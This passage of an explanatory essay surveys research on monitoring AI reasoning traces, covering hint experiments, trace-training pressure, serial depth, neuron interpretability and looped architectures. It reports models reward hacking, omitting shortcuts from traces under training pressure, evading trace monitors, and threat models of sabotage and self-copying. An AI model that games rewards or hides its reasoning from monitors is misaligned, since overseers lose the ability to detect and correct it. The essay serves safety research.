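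The results behind these averages vary widely by model and hint. For some combinations, more than 90 per cent of cases had an acknowledgement in the trace but none in the answer. The figures also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, since the text can mention the professor's opinion without stating that the model followed it.

Chance makes hint experiments harder to interpret. Suppose a model chooses B in 30 out of 100 attempts without a hint, and in 40 out of 100 with one. Roughly 30 of those 40 attempts would have ended in B anyway, so there is no reason to expect their traces to mention the hint. If the traces of the other ten all mention it, the model has disclosed every case in which the hint changed its answer, but a researcher who counts all 40 as influenced would report a disclosure rate of 25 per cent. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released OpenAI's test suite in *Open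 Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, with a new method of filtering out cases where this kind of noise dominates.

Developers can also teach disclosure. Siegel and Turpin describe verbalization fine-tuning, in which a model learns to acknowledge when cues in the prompt affect its reasoning. After reinforcement learning, every model exploited such cues, but only the models with this fine-tuning admitted it, and they almost always did. The test cues were not among those used in the fine-tuning, so the models had learned more than a fixed list. But they were all cues of a kind that researchers would think to plant. A model that has learned to report the influence of a professor's opinion may still not report a bias that nobody knows it has, such as one toward selling supplements.

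### Tasks too hard to do without writing

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, accept that traces are incomplete but argue that developers should still monitor them. They give two reasons why monitoring might work. The first is propensity, meaning that a model may tend to write down its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. The second is necessity, meaning that a model may be unable to complete harder tasks without writing down its reasoning.

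The argument from necessity depends on information moving only upward through the network's layers. If a network has 100 layers and, for simplicity, each layer carries out one step of a calculation, a chain of dependent steps can be at most 100 long in one forward pass. Working on more tokens at once doesn't lengthen the chain, because information passing between tokens also moves only upward. When the model writes down a result, the next forward pass can take it in at the bottom layer and continue for another 100 steps. A calculation with 1,000 dependent steps therefore has to go through the text at least nine times.

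This guarantees that the trace contains some of the information the model uses, but not that anyone can understand it, because a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues combine the architectural fact with the observation that models tend to write in ordinary language, and call the result the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its trace as working memory, and by default people can understand that trace.

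Their argument for safety also requires the most serious harms to be difficult in this sense. They think many are, especially sabotage or a model's attempt to copy itself elsewhere, which would involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. They leave open whether the worst harms in general are this difficult, and expect fewer to be as people routinely give AI systems high-stakes work. For example, a system that already controls a payment account can do damage in one short step.

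There is practical evidence that reading traces helps. Models that exploited flaws in their training have written things like "Let's hack" before doing so. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o read the traces of a stronger reasoning model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. This could be far more effective at detecting cheating than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs. Christiano wanted the overseer in amplification to be stronger than the model, but a weaker overseer may be enough if the model writes its intentions down.

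Korbak and colleagues admit that they can't tell how much of this success depends on models needing to write out their reasoning. A model didn't have to write "Let's hack" to hack. If it wrote the words out of habit, a different training method could stop it from writing them without stopping the hacking.

### What the hints say about necessity

A model needs very little computation to read that a professor favours A and then choose A. When it doesn't mention the professor, this shows a weak propensity to disclose on a task that required no writing, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim about hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues similarly criticise faithfulness tests in general for not separating propensity from necessity and for mostly using simple questions and answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites earlier work by Emmons and colleagues, which found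 that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

The hint results do count against a looser use of the argument that treats an innocent-looking trace as evidence that a model is safe. If the model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, the trace may look innocent only because the model left something out. Korbak and colleagues include this in their list of limitations.

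The results also expose a gap on hard tasks. Suppose the iron patient took fifteen medicines, and the model had to fit a supplement into a daily schedule that kept each one apart from the things it reacts with. The model might need pages of text to work that out. A bias toward selling the most expensive brand could decide between two equally good schedules without needing any text, so the trace would contain all the difficult reasoning and nothing about the bias. The model's need to write out its reasoning protects a reader best when the harm itself requires that reasoning, as when a model has to plan how to hide a theft over many steps. It protects much less against a simple motive attached to honest hard work, and such a motive resembles a hint.

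Two reports from 2026 fit this division. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue to bad behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote that Google's Gemini 4 Argon can often get past trace monitors but does worse on hard tasks while evading them.

### Training on the trace at Google

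A trace can stay informative only if training gives the model no incentive to make it look better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimated the effect of training on the trace by analysing an existing run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, for example with code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

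Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. The training run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the traces, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

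The 61 per cent is easy to misread. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80, a drop of only a tenth, even though the telltale words fell by more than half. Perhaps the model still mentioned many of its shortcuts but in fewer or milder words. In any case, a developer who tracked the wording would have seen a large improvement while the cheating increased.

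In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, the hacking vocabulary stayed roughly constant. This is reasonable evidence that the pressure on the thoughts caused the change in wording, though we can't tell from one small run on each side how large the effect would be elsewhere.

A penalty on the trace is one form of such pressure, and a simple example shows why it goes wrong. Suppose a correct-looking solution earns 1 point. An honest attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time, a shortcut always succeeds, and a shortcut that appears in the trace loses 0.8 points.

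| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the penalty, taking a shortcut and mentioning it in the trace scores lower than honest work. But taking the shortcut without mentioning it still scores highest, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that. Some traces will happen to leave the shortcut out, those traces score higher, and training makes traces like them more common, even if the model never plans to deceive anyone. To reduce the shortcuts themselves, developers would need evidence from outside the trace, such as a check of whether the code works.

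The same thing can happen to any step with a visible part and a hidden part. Training on the visible part improves the hidden part only to the extent that the model can't separate them. Christiano had this worry about training away the problems that interpretability tools reveal. Ought's process supervision carries the same risk because it asks people to judge steps by their text. Korbak and colleagues list direct supervision of traces as a threat to monitoring for this reason. They don't reject it outright, because it might also make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. The 2022 advice to supervise the reasoning therefore conflicts with the 2025 advice to leave it alone, and nobody has shown how to get the benefits of both.

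### How much pressure is too much

Other cases have ended better. OpenAI found in 2026 that it had accidentally graded traces in some of the training runs behind released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well people could monitor the models, although it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research concluded that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. OpenAI still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage and aims to avoid it.

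The 2025 experiments with o3-mini and GPT-4o are consistent with this. When OpenAI's researchers made the trace monitor part of the reward, a low level of optimization produced more capable and better aligned agents, but nobody knows in advance how much optimization is safe. Korbak and colleagues treated the amount and type of tolerable pressure as an open research question. The Google run and the OpenAI incidents provide two data points, but no one has mapped how safety varies with the amount of pressure.

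Training can also put indirect pressure on the trace. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so training the answers to sound agreeable may change how the model reasons in the trace. If people who rate answers can see the traces, their preferences may affect later training. And if developers repair the flaws in training tasks that a monitor finds, the flaws that remain in the next run are the ones that models exploited without writing about it. Google avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's review, but it does use their findings to repair its training environments. Korbak and colleagues compare the effect of such repairs to evolutionary pressure. This pressure is much weaker than a direct penalty, but it is hard to avoid, since a developer who found a flaw and left it in place would be training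 the model to exploit it.

### Rewarding traces for being informative

Training could also push in the useful direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the model's own output. If Z is the trace and Y the output, the quantity they want to increase is the mutual information

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

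where H(Y) is how uncertain a reader is about the output beforehand and H(Y | Z) is how uncertain they remain after reading the trace. Suppose half of a model's solutions are shortcuts. If the traces give no clue, a reader still has a full bit of uncertainty about which kind is coming. If the two kinds of solution always come with recognisably different traces, the uncertainty is gone and the mutual information is one bit higher.

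The method uses no monitor and no examples labelled good or bad, so it does not reward the model for sounding innocent. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose traces had become less useful. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. The method made all three easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been degraded.

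A reader can learn a lot about an answer from text that had no part in producing it. For example, a rationalisation that ends with "So the answer must be A" predicts the output perfectly. The reward by itself therefore promotes completeness more than causal responsibility. However, Bakker and Anwar report that the trace became more relevant to the final answer, which suggests that the two can improve together. If the result holds at larger scale, it would reduce the conflict between supervising the reasoning and leaving it alone, because developers could train the trace without telling the model which thoughts to avoid.

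### Measuring traces as models improve

OpenAI's researchers define monitorability as how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. This asks for less than faithfulness does. A monitor that reliably detects cheating is useful even if the trace omits a great deal else. The measure in the test suite that Guan and colleagues released is called g-mean², and it multiplies two rates:

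g-mean² = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of good cases left alone).

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores 0.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have started to include another measure called controllability. It is how often a model can follow an instruction about its own trace, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A lower figure suggests that the model is less able to change its reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3 per cent of traces 10,000 characters long. Across more than 13 models in an accompanying study, the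 figures ran from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same models had higher success rates in their final answers, between 37.8 and 69.3 per cent. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had already used the word and then used it four more times.

These results are encouraging, but low controllability isn't universal. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its traces, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) also calls it an open question whether more controllable traces are less monitorable. A model that can avoid a word on request doesn't necessarily hide anything, and the model in Google's small run mentioned its shortcuts less over time though nobody had told it to.

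The trend is less encouraging. In the study that The Decoder reported in March, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, finds that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models, so the effect seems to depend on the particular training. It also finds that better base models and some architectural changes improve what a model can work out without writing. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them together that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

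The gain in unwritten reasoning is the more serious of the two for the argument from necessity. Once a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, the trace shows that reasoning only if the model tends to disclose it, and the hint experiments show that disclosure can fail. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore sets two further conditions for relying on readable traces in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would have to establish which dangerous things a model can do without a trace. They would also have to preserve monitorability during training or train another model to translate the reasoning into text that people can monitor.

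## How much a model does before it writes anything

A reader of a trace can't see what the model computes between one token and the next, so it matters how much it can compute there. The number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent operations can get in one forward pass, before the model has to write something down and read it back. But each layer can carry out a huge number of operations in parallel, so the model can still do a lot of work within that limit.

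### Depth and amount of work

Christiano's shuffling task from 2018 can illustrate the difference. Suppose a network has 12 layers, and each layer can look up where a known shuffle sends all 64 items at once. The network has to find where item x ends up after the same shuffle is applied 40 times. If it followed x through one shuffle per layer, it would get through only 12 shuffles. Instead, the first layer could compute where two shuffles send every item, the second where four do, the third where eight do, and so on. The network could then move x forward by eight shuffles in layer 4 and by the remaining 32 in layer 6. This takes 322 look-ups instead of 40, but only six layers. With all 12 layers, the network could track x through as many as 4,095 shuffles.

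Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it by treating a network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A circuit's depth is its longest path from input to output, and a network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit excludes a giant table of every possible answer. Opaque serial depth measures only the depth between points that people can read, such as the tokens of a trace.

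The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. A neuron in the first hidden layer receives one number, so it does two operations in a row. A neuron in the second layer receives four numbers. It does four operations in a row: it multiplies all four numbers at once, adds the results in two pairs, adds the two sums, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output needs only three because it skips the last step. The longest chain of operations in a row is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network does 47 operations in total.

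Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models they examined has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest at most 11,662. The largest has 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high. The true depths could be lower, since nobody can search every possible circuit for a shallower one.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of operations and give an approximate formula for an ordinary Transformer:

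depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a network can add a list of numbers in pairs, as in the small example. With 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, the depth is 60 × 82 = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling d adds only 5 per cent to it, even though the main tables of weights become four times as large.

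Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown slowly in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have instead lengthened chains of reasoning by having models write more.

The depth of 4,920 counts additions and multiplications, and nobody knows how many of them make up what a person would call a step of reasoning. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, shallow circuits can't solve certain problems that a longer serial computation can, including a general form of planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. But training can fit more reasoning into the same depth, and researchers have taught models to do several steps of a written argument in a single pass. Researchers have to test models to find out what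 they can do within the limit.

### What models can answer at once

In these tests, a model must answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Some questions require it to recall several facts in succession. For example, to name the chemical element with as many protons as a chessboard has squares, the model has to recall that a chessboard has 64 squares before it can use that number to find element 64, gadolinium. The second recall therefore has to finish in a later layer than the first.

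Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested models on questions of this kind with two and three facts. He also tried giving them the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler to read before they answered. In a related experiment, Redwood Research tried filler on relatively easy competition math problems.

| Model and task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two facts | 46% | 60% |
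| Gemini 3 Pro, three facts | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, two facts | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4, three facts | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition mathematics | 45% | 51% |

The filler contains no information about the question, but it probably helps because the network runs its layers over each filler token too, so it can do more work in parallel. The tokens are the same whatever the model computes, so they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, and they hardly change the depth of the computation. Gemini 3 Pro nearly doubled its score on questions with three facts without needing a longer chain. Repeating the mathematics problem many times had a similar effect to filler.

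This weakens any attempt to infer a model's limits from its depth alone. It also means that a long trace could help a model by being long, whatever its content. If a score improves with more written reasoning, we can't assume that the model used the reasoning as written.

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain than the others because users can't turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of the answer for the model and marked a response wrong if it contained any reasoning. This unusual set-up could have lowered the scores, and Greenblatt saw a small chance that it had raised them substantially.

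Earlier studies found that models released before 2024 got no benefit from filler, so this ability is recent. All the models in the table date from 2025. Newer ones probably do better, since OpenAI found in November 2026 that better base models can work out more without writing.

Greenblatt has also tried to measure this ability by how long tasks take people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a person would need for a task that the model gets right half the time. For mathematics without written reasoning, Redwood Research had Opus 4.5 estimate how long the median participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, would need for each problem. Greenblatt thought the estimates were roughly reasonable but would have preferred to time real people. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, the horizon would be too, but its proportional growth from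 one model to the next would stay the same. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends the method to 43 sets of tasks in different fields and to models as recent as GPT-5.5.

A time horizon doesn't measure how many steps a model took, because a person may need several minutes to derive a result that the model memorized during training. For monitoring, it is more useful to know which dangerous tasks a model can do without writing, and a horizon in mathematics is only a rough guide to that.

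In the iron example, answering "With B only" might require a model to recall two facts, which drug tablet B contains and whether iron interferes with that drug. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered nearly half of the questions that required two facts without writing anything first or reading any filler. If a model recalled the wrong drug for tablet B, the mistake might never appear in the trace.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

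Adding 36 and 59 is well within what a model can do at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of Claude, works out the sum along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, and the other finds its last digit. Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. The second path gives a last digit of 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the answer must be 95.

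The schoolbook method takes more sequential steps, because we have to add 6 and 9 to get 15 before we can carry the one into the next column. Claude's two paths can run in parallel, which suits a network with limited depth. Claude produced its explanation about carrying the one in later forward passes, and nothing in its training required that explanation to match how it had computed the sum.

To find the two paths, the researchers first identified features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts people can recognise. They then traced how these features influence one another on the way to the answer, and called each network of influences a circuit. Other experiments had shown that features can affect what a model does. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes one in which researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude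 began mentioning the bridge where it was irrelevant.

The same tracing tool revealed some planning. When Claude had to continue a poem after a line ending in "grab it", it was already preparing the rhyme "rabbit" before it wrote any of the second line. A single pass can evidently prepare for words well beyond the next one, though choosing a rhyme in advance is much simpler than planning a theft.

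These tools recover only a fraction of the computation, partly because researchers usually find features by training a second network to approximate the activity of the first. If the second network fails to reproduce some of that activity, no feature represents it, and it can't appear in the circuit as a recognisable concept. The account of 36 + 59 could therefore be right about both paths and still leave out something else that contributed. It is good evidence that Claude's explanation was wrong, because the tracing found a method the explanation didn't mention, but weaker evidence that the researchers have found everything Claude did.

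### Reading individual neurons

If people could understand a network's own neurons, they wouldn't need a second network to approximate it. For years most researchers thought understanding the neurons was impractical because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron.

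Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped propose that explanation, but argued against it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Some of the best-known evidence for it was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which both have. He also describes neurons in language models that respond to more things as training goes on. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture.

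In a preliminary check of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He cautions that the figures depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as a single thing, and he calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

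In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent isn't a fair comparison, because the older figure came from GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from that model and found that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. This is a fairer comparison with the 2023 result, but the tools had changed, and having one main meaning is a different test from the one the 2023 project used.

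A month later, Goodfire published tests of whether descriptions of neurons can predict what the neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied in each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that a reader could concentrate on a small share of the activity. A judge given a written description of a neuron could also distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

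These are stronger tests than asking whether a neuron looks meaningful, but both leave room for error. A small increase in average error can hide a large effect on a few rare inputs, and those inputs matter for a concealed aim. It is also easier to distinguish a passage from random text than to distinguish a passage about iron supplements from one about calcium supplements. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

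Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports part of Goodfire's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer.

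Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of the essay's examples still looked like mixtures. Cammarata himself says the percentages depend on the definition, so the predictive tests are better evidence than the headline figure.

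### From a neuron to a reason

One of the neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied pushes the open model Llama 3.1 8B towards writing "John". It does this both when the prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron's output has one clear meaning, but we can't tell from it which fact the model has recalled, or why. To find out, we would have to follow the neurons that feed into it.

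The same problem arises with "With B only". Suppose an inspector finds active neurons for iron, medicines and warnings. Those neurons could be active whether the model is recalling a true fact about tablet B, confusing it with a drug of a similar name, or including a warning because answers with warnings scored well in training. The inspector could switch off the neurons that represent the similar drug and see whether the answer changes. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If the answer stays the same, the similar drug may have had no influence, or other neurons may have caused the same confusion.

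They also report that although many neurons take part in recalling a fact, those neurons generally represent concepts related to it. An inspector may therefore be able to piece together the recall from understandable parts, even if no single part is conclusive.

Errors can build up in such an account. If an explanation runs through 20 neurons, each description has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, all 20 will be right only 36 per cent of the time. Nanda also worries that partial knowledge of each neuron won't guarantee a complete picture. Even if every description is right, the neurons could still do something surprising in combination. In the Hindustan Times article's example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Langlois raised a similar problem with meta-execution,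 where each message can look harmless even though together they run a harmful program.

Developers can use neurons for safety without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been given extra training. Informed oversight requires more, because the overseer needs the information the model had about the particular answer. A detector can flag call 7 without showing whether iron interferes with tablet B.

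Most of these results come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the commenter testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on the leading labs' models, whose architectures are secret. The commenter expects at least some of the work to carry over to those models, perhaps until fully recurrent designs become normal.

### Designs that lengthen the unseen chain

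A looped Transformer sends information through the same layers several times, which increases serial depth without adding layers. Sebastian Raschka, a writer on language-model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs each token through 22 blocks of layers and then through the same 22 again. It has the depth of 44 blocks but stores the weights of only 22. Another open model, Ouro, applies 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192. Both models still write tokens in the ordinary way, so they can produce a reasoning trace, but they do more hidden computation before each token.

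Raschka describes experiments in which researchers reused a model's layers to add depth without adding weights. The model could store hardly any more facts, but it got better at mathematical problems with several steps. In another experiment Raschka describes, researchers trained a model that could run a shared set of layers 8, 32 or 64 times. Its score on a test of common sense improved little after about eight loops, while its mathematics and programming benefited from more. Extra loops therefore seem to help most with work that might otherwise need written steps.

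A latent reasoning model also carries its internal state from one step to the next. In a design called COCONUT, the model can skip writing a token and instead feed its final vector, a long list of numbers, back into the network's first layer. The same chain of computation can then continue through several passes with no text in between. The table shows each design applied to the 60-layer example.

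| Design | What carries results back to the bottom layer | Longest unseen chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | Text | 4,920 |
| Looped Transformer that runs all its layers four times | Text, or vectors within a pass | 19,680 |
| Latent reasoning with 1,000 vectors before an answer | Vectors | 4,920,000 |
| Memory of vectors that the model keeps adding to | Vectors, including from earlier tasks | No fixed limit |

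Some designs produce text but also pass vectors directly from one step to the next. The full-bandwidth Transformer, proposed in August 2026, combines each written token with the network's previous final state before the next pass. A reader would see a normal trace, but the model could also be doing a long calculation that the trace doesn't show. In tests on a small base model, the design shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. This effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, so it isn't clear how a finished product would behave.

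Measurements of depth depend heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a stretch of text and revises it repeatedly, whereas an ordinary model writes one token after another. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if people can read them.

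Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for such cases. A point in the computation counts as readable if the model learned from human material to produce text or similar output there, if nobody has added outputs without a human meaning, and if nobody has changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. The last condition excludes cases where a developer encodes a network's vectors as ordinary words and calls the result a trace. People can apply the rule from the design alone, before training begins. However, ordinary training may turn a trace into gibberish without changing the measured depth. The measure can also overstate the danger, as Sheffield and colleagues accept it does for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores high because of long chains of operations that do very little work.

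### What the leading models use

In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model used looping. Kahn (2026) describes the reaction in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors following its example and taking it further.

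Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" and said the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Gizmodo noted that he didn't deny the use of looping. Raschka considers looping highly likely but says a model with more ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well. In November, Sheffield and colleagues could still cite only press reports. So no leading model is publicly known to reason from token to token in internal vectors, and the reports about Astra concern a much smaller change. Among leading open models, Kimi K3 has unusually high depth for its number of layers because it uses a kind of recurrent layer. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning.

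Sheffield and colleagues equate a doubling of depth with years of ordinary growth, though a factor of two is small beside the millions of operations in the table. They think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, but the cause is disputed. Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause. Raschka suspects that Astra writes shorter traces mainly because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar results, but he doubts that this makes Sol much less interpretable. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder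 for reasons unrelated to architecture. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare two models that differ only in depth, and outsiders don't have such a pair.

Looping can also save money, which gives developers a reason to use it whatever its effect on oversight. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Raschka describes a September 2026 study that matched the models for computation per token, number of weights and memory, and found a much smaller saving of about 7 to 18 per cent in training. Even that saving would appeal to a company that spends billions on training.

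OpenAI still wants to read its models' reasoning. Pachocki told reporters that the company would need to extend its monitoring of traces, get models to write more, or add other methods such as activation monitoring, which looks for warning signs in the network's internal activity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also reports that OpenAI thinks Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

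Sheffield and colleagues want developers to publish the depth of their models, but they admit that the measured depth may not rise by much if models that already do long calculations in vectors can also send vectors to one another. In a system of subcalls, that change would remove the text that passes between the steps. The iron log would then list which call had contacted which, with a string of numbers in place of "Is my iron low?"
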